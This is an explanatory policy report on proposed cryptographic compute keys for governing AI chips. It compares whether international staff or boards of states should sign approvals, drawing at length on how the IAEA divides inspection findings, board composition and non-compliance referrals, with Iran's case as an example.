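# Dividing control of AI compute keys between international staff and boards of states

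## What is a compute key, and who could hold one?

A compute key is a secret cryptographic key used to sign approvals that AI chips would require before running certain workloads or accepting new rules. The idea comes from compute governance, which tries to steer artificial intelligence through the specialised processors that the largest models need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for starting with hardware. People can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, but training a leading model often takes thousands of physical chips in a large data centre, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making those chips. Some proposals would let an international body approve what the chips do. No international body holds a compute key today, so any account of how one would work describes a proposed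 design.

Suppose a company wants to start a very large training run. Its engineers have loaded the data and submitted the job, but a building full of expensive processors sits idle because a control circuit on each chip is checking for a signature on this particular job and there is none. The company has already sent an international body a file describing how much computing the run would use, what the model is for, and which safety tests it would have to pass. Before the run can start, somebody there has to read the file, somebody has to decide whether to allow the run, and somebody has to use the key to sign the job.

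Who could hold a key depends on how international organizations divide their work. The countries that join an organization are its member states, and their delegates take instructions from their own governments. The secretariat is the professional staff, who owe their duty to the organization rather than to their home states. Many organizations also have a board, a smaller group of member states that makes decisions between meetings of the full membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has inspectors on its staff and a board of 35 states. A Brazilian inspector works for the agency and does not represent Brazil, as a Brazilian delegate on the board would.

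### What the chip checks

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the holder runs a calculation on the message and the private key. The result is a string of digits, the signature, that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since, but they cannot use the public key to make a new signature. A chip therefore needs to store only the public key to check signatures, and the signer can be on another continent and needs no help from the chip's owner.

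*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes writing the public keys into each device during assembly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another design that stores them in read-only memory. Replacing a key holder could then mean replacing the chip, unless the designers let the old key be used to approve a new one. States negotiating over who should hold the key would therefore also be negotiating partly over how chips are made, and those chips stay in service for years.

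In the case above, the signature covers a single workload. It could instead cover an operating licence, which is a time-limited permission for a chip to work normally. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which a small co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews, though the chip maker may run the system. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari cites a scheme from the research institute RAND in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Under such a system, the key holder can switch a chip off without issuing an order, simply by not renewing its licence.

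A signature could also cover a ruleset, the rules stored on a chip about which computations it may run. Aarne and Petrie's examples include a rule that chips will not train a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. A chip accepts an update to its rules only if the right parties, called approvers, have signed it. In the basic version, every approver must sign, and each update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep running on old rules. A device with expired rules locks down or falls back on a restrictive minimum set. To stop a single approver from forcing this by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the life of the existing rules.

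Licences and rulesets could be abused in different ways. A licence applies to particular chips, and so to particular owners, and Aarne and Petrie warn that an authority could use it to restrict chosen users arbitrarily. A ruleset is more like legislation, since it binds all the chips at once. They point out, though, that a controlling bloc could write a general rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country.

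Several parties can share control of either kind of signature. Under a k-of-n rule, approval requires at least k of the n key holders. If five parties hold keys and the chip requires three valid signatures, any three of them can start the training run. If two refuse or lose their keys, the other three can still proceed, but if three refuse, the run is blocked. In general, it takes k holders to approve a run and n − k + 1 to block it. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at n − k, which is one too few, since two refusals out of five still leave the three signatures needed.) A 5-of-5 rule gives every holder a veto, and a 1-of-5 rule lets any holder approve alone.

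The effect of a signing rule depends on what the signature is for. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. This 1-of-n rule makes disabling a chip as hard as possible, because every one of those states has to withhold its licence.

### The start switch and the guarantee processor

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues from AI policy institutes, universities and OpenAI described a "start switch" for the riskiest AI training runs. Either several parties would control it jointly or a governing third party would control it. The holders would cast digital votes and vetoes, and the chips would start a job only if all the required parties had signed it. Sastry and colleagues compare the switch to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that more than one authorized person must open. They mention government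 regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders, but don't specify who inside an international body would sign.

The paper calls the proposal speculative and says that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Its authors disagree about which of its mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Their main worry is that spreading control, while making it harder for one reckless developer to impose a risk on everyone, also gives each veto holder enormous power over other people's research. The holders also need to know about a run to vote sensibly on it, but its details may be commercial secrets, so somebody has to decide how much of the company's file each voter sees. With a board of states, the voters may include the governments of the company's foreign competitors.

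A design published a year later moves the decision from individual runs to the rules that runs must follow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the design. The paper is part of a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, in which Aarne and Petrie also work out the international uses. The design relies on a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Instructions and data pass through it on their way in and out, so it can count computations, keep a record that outsiders can verify, and block a job that breaks the stored ruleset.

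This changes the work of whoever holds the keys. Under a start switch, somebody has to judge every large run as it comes. Under a ruleset, the approvers might agree on rules a few times a year, and the chips would apply them automatically. Aarne and Petrie do not think a ruleset will make the start switch unnecessary, at least for some time. A program on a chip would have to work out from technical data alone whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous, and often the danger lies in what people do with the result. They expect a mixture, in which the rules prohibit some kinds of training outright and developers of other powerful models share verifiable test results. Somebody would still have to judge those results.

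### Four jobs and one signature

Deciding about the company's training run involves four jobs. The first is to find the facts: how large the run is, what the tests showed, and whether the file is accurate. The second is to judge those facts against a standard. The third is to choose a response, which the judgment alone doesn't settle. If the body finds that the company skipped a required test, it might still let the run proceed on conditions, or it might refuse the run and cut off the company's other chips as well. Fourth, someone has to carry out that choice.

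At the IAEA, broadly, the staff report what they find, and the board decides whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to take the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot enforce the board's decisions itself. It works with the consent of the states that have signed up and, as Ansari notes, has no power to disable a nuclear facility remotely. Governments must impose any sanctions, and a government can decline to do so because it disagrees with the board, or because it has a contract with the offending state, even if it agrees with the board.

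A compute key removes that gap. Signing, or refusing to sign, both makes the decision and carries it out. The chips run or stay idle whether or not any government has agreed to enforce the decision. Whoever holds the key therefore has more power over the chips that check for it than any organ of the IAEA has over a reactor. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of computing to remain outside any such system, and a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ones without the mechanism, which would give the others time to react. But for the chips that do check for the key, there is no later stage at which somebody else can catch a mistake.

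Custody of the key can therefore matter more than the wording of a treaty. Suppose a treaty lets the board decide whether a training run may go ahead but gives the staff the key. Even if the board votes to allow the run, the chips need a signature that only the staff can make. Staff who believe the run is dangerous could delay signing, and staff under pressure from a powerful government could sign without any vote. If the delegates held the key instead, they could sign without reading the staff's safety report. In either case, a lawyer could say who had exceeded their authority, but only after the run had been started or delayed.

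### What exists at the end of 2026

Ansari, a computer scientist, reviewed the published engineering and policy work in April 2026 and rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Control of training runs by several key holders has no prototype and is the only one of the 20 with no rating above speculative. Nobody has settled how the holders would manage their keys, what happens if one of them doesn't respond, who picks the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add. Half of these questions concern institutional design more than chips.

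Ansari rates off-switches built into chips, hardware-enforced licences and the guarantee processor one step higher, as technically plausible but in need of research and development. Remote disablement has the same technical rating, but Ansari calls it politically speculative because many states would not accept foreign control of their computing. Ansari based the ratings on documents, not hardware tests, and used the more cautious source where sources disagreed, so the ratings may understate unpublished work inside chip companies.

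Some of the technology needed for a compute key is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 processor has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture, runs a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware, and can prove facts about its own state to a remote party. A large stock of AI chips therefore already checks for the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia built these features to protect customers who share cloud computers, and they don't amount to a treaty mechanism. According to Ansari's sources, the secure mode could not yet span several processors at once, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands, though Nvidia had suggested adding this capability in its next generation. Intel also sells a product that unlocks chip features by licence, which at least shows that this approach works commercially.

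Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Physical inspection of data centres is already possible. A new international body could therefore start on the first of the four jobs almost immediately, but would have to wait years for the on-chip mechanisms needed for the last.

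National politics is moving towards locating chips before licensing them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to locate advanced chips. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, whose final text was still being negotiated (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tool for verifying the location and identity of chips, which already covers more than 100,000 processors (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

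Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters about a plan to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, and Infobae reports that next year he will propose requiring every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That would be a full operating licence under US law. If it passes, the first working compute keys may well be national, and an international body would have to persuade whoever holds them to give them up or share them.

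### Staff, states or both

There are three options for who signs for the company with the idle chips. The first is for the secretariat to hold the key. Its specialists would examine the file and sign if satisfied, much as a drug regulator approves a medicine. This would let the people who understand the evidence act on it directly, but it would also let international civil servants, whom voters cannot remove, halt an industry on which governments increasingly depend.

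Alternatively, states could hold the key, either through a board that votes or by each government keeping one of several keys under a k-of-n rule. Aarne and Petrie lean toward this option when they picture major states and blocs as the approvers, because they argue that no major state would accept rules that others could impose on it. Governments, which have to live with the consequences, would then make the decision, but their disputes over other matters could also affect it.

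The remaining option is a two-key rule, which would require both the secretariat and the board to approve each decision. Each could then check the other, but could also block it. Who needs to sign may also depend on what is being signed. For example, the board could sign the ruleset and leave individual training runs to the staff, or the staff could suspend a licence that only the board could cancel permanently.

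## How does the IAEA divide the work between inspectors and governors?

The IAEA has divided its decisions between staff and states since its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957. The staff can open a case against a state, but the governors, who represent states on the board, decide it. As written, the Statute requires the governors to wait for the staff to bring a case. A single paragraph, Article XII.C, sets out this division, and lawyers still disagree about exactly how it separates the two roles.

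### From the inspector to the Security Council

Inspectors carry out the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, which can include sampling a laboratory for traces of undeclared uranium. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, they must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The board must call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the problem isn't corrected within a reasonable time, the board may cut off nuclear assistance to the state and ask for material and equipment back.

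*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt 2009) splits the procedure into five steps. Inspectors report to the Director General, who sends the report to the board. The board then makes a formal finding, calls for a remedy and reports to the UN, either one step at a time or all at once. Goldschmidt used to run the agency's safeguards department, so he had written some of these reports. In practice, the board reports to the UN by passing a resolution that asks the Director General to send the text there, so the staff handle the documents before and after the governors decide.

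Of the four jobs in a compute decision, the one that people argue about at the IAEA is judging the facts against the standard.

The board's own penalties look weak today because the drafters of 1956 expected the agency to supply nuclear material. Under Article XI, a government that wanted material for a project would explain the project's purpose and extent, and the agency could send qualified people to examine the project. The board would decide whether to approve it after considering whether it was feasible, its safety standards were adequate, and the applicant had the money and trained people to run it. Under Article IX, the agency could keep nuclear material in its own depots, spread out so that no one country or region held a large share. Article VII counts guards as agency staff.

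The IAEA's Statute allows it to supply nuclear material to states, but states got most of their reactors and fuel from each other, so this power never mattered much. It is still the closest thing in the Statute to a compute key, because an authority that supplies something can stop supplying it without asking anyone to impose sanctions. The drafters divided the power so that experts would examine each application, the board would approve it, and the staff would guard the material.

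### Independent staff, voting states

Article VII forbids the Director General and the staff to seek or take instructions from any source outside the agency, or to disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. Every member state promises not to try to influence them. The agency hires first for competence and integrity, and second for geographical spread.

This duty requires inspectors to disregard instructions from any single government, but it doesn't protect staff from governments acting together through the board, because the board is part of the agency. Article VII puts the Director General under the board's authority and control, so he must obey its valid resolutions. The board appoints him for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members. It also writes the regulations on how staff are hired, paid and dismissed.

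A treaty that copied Article VII and gave the compute key to the Director General would therefore let the board order him to sign. If the drafters wanted the staff's signature to check the states, they would also have to bar the board from giving instructions about it. The IAEA's reporting duty already has some of this protection. It is in the Statute, so the board cannot repeal it by resolution.

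Under Article VI, each governor has one vote, nobody has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the board, or 24 of the 35 governors, so if only 24 come and all of them vote, 13 can find a state in non-compliance. The number can be lower still if abstentions are left out of the count, as they usually are in international bodies. With all 35 present and 15 abstaining, 11 votes would be enough. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so the governors must agree more widely to set the agency's spending than to report a state to the Security Council. They look for consensus first and vote only when they clearly can't get it, according to Findlay's 2016 analysis for the Arms Control Association, *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*.

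Designers could not copy this rule directly onto a chip, because a chip checks only for a fixed number of signatures, not which governors attended the meeting. If each of 35 governors held a key and the chip required 18 signatures, abstaining would have the same effect as refusing. Governments that abstain at the IAEA to stay out of a dispute leave the decision to the others, but under a k-of-n rule like this one they would help block it. Designers could avoid this by having the governors vote as usual and the staff sign afterwards, but then the staff would hold the key.

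### Who decides that a state has broken its obligations?

Article XII.C makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance". Two sentences later, it directs the board to call for a remedy to any non-compliance "it finds". The Statute doesn't explain how the inspectors' determination differs from the board's finding.

On one reading, the inspectors judge whether a state has complied, and once they report non-compliance, the board's remaining steps follow automatically. This could force reluctant governors to act, but Iran used the same reading to argue that the board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council in February 2006, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". If Iran were right, the inspectors could protect a state from the board by leaving that word out of their reports.

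Goldschmidt thinks it is wrong to distinguish between a breach of an obligation to comply and non-compliance, whichever term the staff choose. The Director General had written that Iran was in breach of its obligation to comply, and had used nearly the same words about Libya, whose secret weapons programme nobody disputed.

According to Findlay, the US government pressed the secretariat in 2003 to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, expecting that a referral to the Security Council would follow. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Iran and did not want the finding yet. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked the agency's lawyers for advice. They said he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the board and whether to use the term, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same in any case. ElBaradei chose "breaches". As of 2016,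 when Findlay was writing, the secretariat had not used "non-compliance" about Iran or in any later case.

The lawyers' advice is hard to reconcile with an article under which inspectors "shall report any non-compliance", but it is easier to understand given that the members have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. The definition in the secretariat's glossary covers any violation of a safeguards agreement, which would include both a late form and a hidden enrichment plant. Somebody has to distinguish minor violations from serious ones, and the Statute gives no test for doing so.

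Goldschmidt argues that a failure to declare nuclear material or activities cannot be treated as a minor technical lapse, and that it must count as non-compliance if it lasted a long time or the state deliberately hid it. A plausible military purpose makes it worse. His list of clear cases also includes obstructing inspectors and starting to build a nuclear facility without telling the agency. In less clear cases, such as slow access or slightly inconsistent accounts, he would let the safeguards department and the Director General judge when the problems justify a special report. Most of his list would apply to computing with little change, covering undeclared chips, undeclared training runs and data centres that inspectors may not enter.

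Goldschmidt and Findlay agree that the governors still make the final judgment. Goldschmidt accepts that even when the Director General has reported a technical and legal case of non-compliance, the board need not make a finding if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one. But the staff have power over what information the governors see, and that power has grown. The reports now come from a department of inspectors and analysts, and the Director General may try to settle a matter with the state before the board hears of it.

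The board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but it also decides whether non-compliance has occurred. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the drafters wrote "shall" and not "may", so referral is mandatory, though it concedes that repeating to the Council what it already knows may serve little purpose. Findlay also treats "shall" as binding. The word is binding, but the duty most naturally covers only non-compliance that the board has found, and nothing compels the board to find any. Goldschmidt reads the duty this way, and adds that the Statute sets no deadline. The governors closed the South Korean and Egyptian cases without a finding, and when they found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, they left the timing of the report for later.

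Other documents suggest that the board has discretion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. According to Findlay, these agreements cover non-compliance in two paragraphs without using the word. They let the agency decide what counts as non-compliance and whether to tell the Security Council, and they require the board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* also found that none of the non-compliance cases had followed the process in the Statute and the safeguards agreements. Until it makes a finding, the board has discretion in practice and, on the better reading, in law.

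Goldschmidt proposes that any report by the Director General on a particular state should count as a report of non-compliance unless it states otherwise. Governors could still decide what to do, but they could no longer pretend that nobody had made an accusation. One objection is that staff would write fewer such reports and put awkward findings in the annual safeguards review, where they attract less notice. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely because staff would never risk appearing to have covered up what later proved to be a secret programme. The 2003 episode gives some reason to doubt this, since the Director General used a different word when powerful members were divided over the original one.

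### Thirteen designated seats and twenty-two elected

Members outside the board have no say in any of this. The General Conference can send most reports meant for the UN back to the board with recommendations, but Article V makes an exception for reports of non-compliance. Member states have argued for seventy years over which 35 governments should sit on the board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces this dispute through the agency's archives.

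Each year the outgoing board fills the designated seats. It picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the board adds the most advanced member from each area that has none of the ten. There are currently 13 designated members. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, 11 each year, and nearly all of those seats belong to particular areas. The IAEA (2025) announced the latest 11 in September 2025.

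The table compares the board's designated and elected seats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* lists the whole board for 2023–24. Removing the 22 states elected in 2022 and 2023 leaves the designated members.

| Area | Designated members, 2023–24 | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
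| Latin America | Argentina | 5 |
| Western Europe | Finland, France, Germany, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
| Shared between areas | – | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

A designated seat lasts a year, but the board may designate the same state again without limit. Most elected members have to step down after their two years. Ten states sat on the first board of 1957 as the most advanced in the world or in their area, and nine of them, counting Russia for the Soviet Union, held designated seats in 2023–24. Argentina had taken the place of the tenth, Brazil. In 1969 a US delegate spoke of "11 de facto permanent members", and since 2015 Iran has complained that this part of the board perpetuates itself. That description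 is fair, because the board judges which states are most advanced and nobody outside has to agree. Mayhew found that 1957 was the only time the board explained which states qualified as world leaders and which as the best of their area.

### The quarrel of 1956

The first American draft, from 1955, proposed a board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to other principal producers and contributors, and six to elected members. Israel's government replied that no major international organization chose its governing body in such a tortuous way. When twelve governments met in Washington in early 1956, they spent much of their time on the balance between designated and elected seats.

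Most of the twelve accepted some designated seats because the agency would depend on what the advanced states contributed. Belgium, a large uranium producer through its colony in the Congo, went further and claimed seats for producers as a right, arguing that there would be no agency without their material. Burma's government feared a "monopoly" by a few countries, and Denmark's government disliked sorting nations into groups of unequal status. India's delegate predicted that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation" at least as bad as any the world had seen. Egypt asked whether states claiming seats for their superiority in atomic energy shouldn't have to prove that superiority.

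The negotiators settled on a board of 23 members. Ten would be the most advanced states, five chosen worldwide and five by area. Three would be other uranium producers and suppliers of technical help, and the General Conference would elect the last ten. India, the sharpest critic of the arrangement in 1956, had been the first to suggest dividing the world into eight areas. The rule of one seat per area gave it a lasting place on the board, beginning with the designated seat for South Asia on the first board. By 1969 an Indian delegate was welcoming an account of the Statute in which the most advanced states had to take part directly and continuously.

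Africa did much worse. The Statute grouped it with the Middle East, and South Africa got the designated seat for the combined area. African candidates then lost elections for the open seats, once at the same conference that had just voted to give the area more of them. For a time Ghana and Tunisia attended the board as observers without a vote, which some governments called second-class membership. A 1961 amendment enlarged the board to 25 members. A 1970 amendment enlarged it to 34, abolished the special seats for uranium producers and made Africa a separate area. Egypt's question remained unanswered because the Statute still contained no test of which states were most advanced.

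### One easy amendment and one impossible one

From 1977, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian governments pressed for more elected seats on the board, and year after year the General Conference asked the board to continue discussing the matter. When the People's Republic of China joined the agency in 1984, the board recommended an extra designated seat for it, unanimously and without discussion, and the General Conference agreed the same year. China has sat on the board ever since, although the amendment took legal effect only in 1990. Governments found it easy to admit a powerful newcomer when no sitting member had to give up a seat. Pakistan's delegate contrasted China's quick admission with his own area's requests for seats, which it had been making for seven years.

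Some governments tried to have the designated seats allocated by measurement rather than judgment. In 1982 Spain proposed giving them to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had checked. Spain projected that 20 states would qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987, and a later version of the proposal fixed the board at 44 seats. The United States objected that a board of that size would struggle to reach consensus and would begin to resemble a legislature. In 1988 a working group compared six criteria for sharing out seats: the number of members in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contribution. It concluded that looking for a single criterion was futile.

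In 1995 the board set up an expert group to draw up criteria for "most advanced". By 1997 the experts had fair support for a list but could not agree how to weight the items on it. This isn't surprising, since any set of weights favours some states over others. A state with many reactors and no uranium, for example, wants reactors to count for more. The board's chairman proposed adopting the list as non-binding guidance within a larger package, but the African Group and Morocco proposed rival amendments and the package failed. Mayhew finds no comparable attempt since.

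In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. Two-thirds of all members must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and as of September 2026 it was not in force. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, out of the 120 required. The number required rises as new states join. It grew from 96 to 120 between 2007 and 2025, or by about 1.3 a year, while acceptances grew by one a year from 2017 to 2025. If both trends continued, the amendment would never take effect.

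It also requires a list assigning every member to an area, which the board and the General Conference must each approve by 90% of those voting. Nobody has published one. Some officials told Mayhew that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive, while others said there were several. By Mayhew's count, 12 members belonged to no area in September 2026 and so could not stand for election. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join one before the Far East group let it in after the 2025 conference.

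Each change to the board has taken longer to come into force than the one before. The 1961 amendment took about a year and a half, the 1970 amendment less than three years, and China's seat about six years. The 1999 amendment is still not in force after 27 years. Members of an AI treaty may likewise have to keep its original rules for decades.

### What would "most advanced" measure for AI?

Negotiators could borrow the IAEA's formula to choose the members of an AI board, but they would have to decide what it should measure. Ranking states by chip production, installed computing power or leading models would give seats to different states.

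Chip production is the counterpart of uranium. Belgium's 1956 argument fits the chip makers fairly well, since only they can build the keys into the hardware, and without keyed chips the body would have nothing to sign for. This measure would favour South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory, the United States, where the leading processor designers are, and China, which is building its own industry. If it counted machinery, it would also favour Japan and the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Taiwan, where factories make most of the leading AI processors, would come at or near the top, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. Diplomats in 1956 argued over which Chinese government to invite, and a seat rule that ranked Taiwan first would reopen that dispute from the start.

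Ranking countries by the number of AI chips installed in each would put the United States first and China second. The order below them would depend on who was building data centres that year, and some of Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would get seats. This is Spain's 1982 proposal with chips in place of reactors. A great advantage is that it answers Egypt's objection, because inspectors would have to count the chips anyway. It would also give governments a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide, though perhaps also a reason to build more. It would be hard to decide which country some chips should count for. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi could count for the United Arab Emirates, which hosts it, or for the United States, whose laws bind the owner, and one large site might decide a seat.

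Ranking states by their leading models comes closest to reflecting what people fear from AI and the expertise a board would need. The United States and China would again lead, with France, Britain, South Korea and Canada among the contenders for the next places. But the ranking depends on the choice of tests and can change within months. Location is also a problem here, because a company can have its headquarters in California, its researchers in London and its training run in a third country, and three governments could claim the model.

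The two largest powers would have seats under any of these measures, so the choice of measure mainly affects the next eight or so designated seats and the seats reserved for areas. In the IAEA's combined area of the Middle East and South Asia, a Gulf state might get the seat if countries were ranked by chips, while India would get it if they were ranked by research. A majority on a 35-member board is 18 votes, so those seats could decide whether a training run goes ahead.

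Installed computing power is the best of the three measures. The group of 1988 was right that no single factor gives an ideal board, but the experts of the 1990s found no way to combine several. A figure that inspectors can check is also better than a phrase that sitting members interpret for themselves. The treaty could name the measure and leave the technical details to an annex that members can change without a full amendment. It would also need a way for states to appeal the count, because the inspectors' figures would determine which governments sat on the board that supervised the inspectors.

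## What have the governors done with the inspectors' findings?

The Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards obligations and reported all six to the UN Security Council, Iran twice. Inspectors also reported undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt, but the board closed both cases without a finding of non-compliance. The board did not formally reject the inspectors' facts in any of the eight countries. It decided whether those facts amounted to non-compliance and when to tell the Security Council.

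Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022) lists the six cases by year. It puts Iran under 2006, when the board first reported it, although the board had made its finding in September 2005. The table gives the dates of both the finding and the report because they have been far apart for Iran.

| State | What the agency had established | Finding | Report to the Security Council | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
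| Iraq | Secret enrichment programme, exposed after the Gulf War | 1991 | 1991 | Condemned Iraq and demanded full disclosure |
| Romania | Laboratory-scale plutonium separation under the old regime | 1992 | 1992 | Nothing |
| North Korea | Plutonium accounts that did not match samples; refusal to open two sites | 1993 | 1993 | Urged it to comply; no nuclear sanctions until its 2006 bomb test |
| Libya | Secret weapons programme, which Libya had just renounced | 2004 | 2004 | Welcomed Libya's decision |
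| Iran | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | September 2005 | February 2006 | Six resolutions by 2010, several with sanctions |
| Syria | Reactor built in secret | June 2011 | June 2011 | Nothing |
| Iran again | Failure to explain undeclared material and activities | June 2025 | September 2026 | Met in October 2026; Russia and China can veto new measures |
| South Korea | Laboratory-scale enrichment and plutonium separation | None (2004) | None | – |
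| Egypt | Undeclared material and small irradiation experiments | None (2005) | None | – |

Of the seven reports, only the 2006 report on Iran led directly to new sanctions. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait. Romania and Libya had admitted their violations before the board decided, so the Security Council had nothing to punish. The governors can refer a case to the Council, but the outcome depends mostly on the five permanent members, who have agreed on a serious penalty less often than readers might expect from the word "referral".

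### How much do inspectors have to prove?

Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, and the safeguards agreements don't require them to. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement lets the board report a state when the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Carlson found, in a review of the negotiations compiled by American participants, that the drafters wanted the board to be able to act even without a definitive finding of non-compliance. The model agreement also gives inspectors the task of detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they don't have to show what the missing material was for.

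Carlson doesn't think the board can treat every gap in its knowledge as a diversion. In his view, the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must first seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. He also reads non-compliance as a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, because only something that grave belongs before the Security Council. The secretariat's glossary counts any violation as non-compliance. The choice of definition can decide a case about a few milligrams of plutonium in an old laboratory, though it makes no practical difference for a hidden weapons programme.

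### Iran from 2003 to 2015

By November 2003 the Director General had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years, including uranium enrichment and experiments in separating plutonium. He called these acts breaches rather than "non-compliance".

The board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, citing breaches described in the report of November 2003. The governors had known about these breaches for 22 months, and the main change in that time was diplomatic. Iran had suspended enrichment during its talks with Britain, France and Germany, but in August 2005, a month before the finding, it restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. After the finding, the board delayed its report to the Security Council until February 2006.

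The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions and had a committee of its members oversee them. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and monitoring in exchange for the suspension of the sanctions. According to the United Nations meeting record, the deal also contained a "snapback" clause for restoring them, and Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025. Most Council members hold that the six resolutions came back into force the next month. Russia and China say that this was unlawful and that the sanctions expired in October 2025.

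Defenders of the board can cite this first case as the one where waiting plausibly helped, since Iran's enrichment work stopped for much of the two years. Nobody can say whether an early referral would have stopped it for longer or ended the talks at once. The board had to guess how Tehran would react, which it couldn't learn from the inspectors' samples.

### The finding of 12 June 2025

The second case began when inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. They asked where the material had come from and where it was now. According to Newsday, Iran has given no technically credible answer since 2019.

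On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the governors a full assessment of these questions. Twelve days later the board found that Iran's many failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. It added that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which is the test in paragraph 19. Using both grounds was prudent because Iran's 2006 objection, that the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance", did not apply to paragraph 19.

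IAEA staff still leave the legal label "non-compliance" to the states on the board, though they will say plainly that a country has breached an obligation. Grossi's report of 4 June 2026 to the board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), sets out the history and uses "non-compliance" only when quoting the governors. In his own words, he calls the loss of access "a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance" and says that Iran is acting contrary to its agreement by not sending early designs of new facilities.

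The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and the sponsors of the later referral also date the finding to that month. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates it to June 2026 and presents it as a response to Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The board did pass a resolution on 10 June 2026, which the IAEA published under the same title, but it contains no new finding. In it the governors only "recall" the 2025 finding and regret that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance over the past 12 months.

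The year matters because Israel began its attack on 13 June 2025, one day after the finding. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, argued after the referral that Iran had never been in non-compliance, since the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. His argument has some merit for the period after the bombing, when the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for their safety. But the finding concerned Iran's conduct since 2019, and the governors adopted it before the first strike. His argument would be much stronger if the Arms Control Association's date were right.

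### Fifteen months of waiting

Having made the finding, the board owed the Security Council a report. It put off sending one at five meetings.

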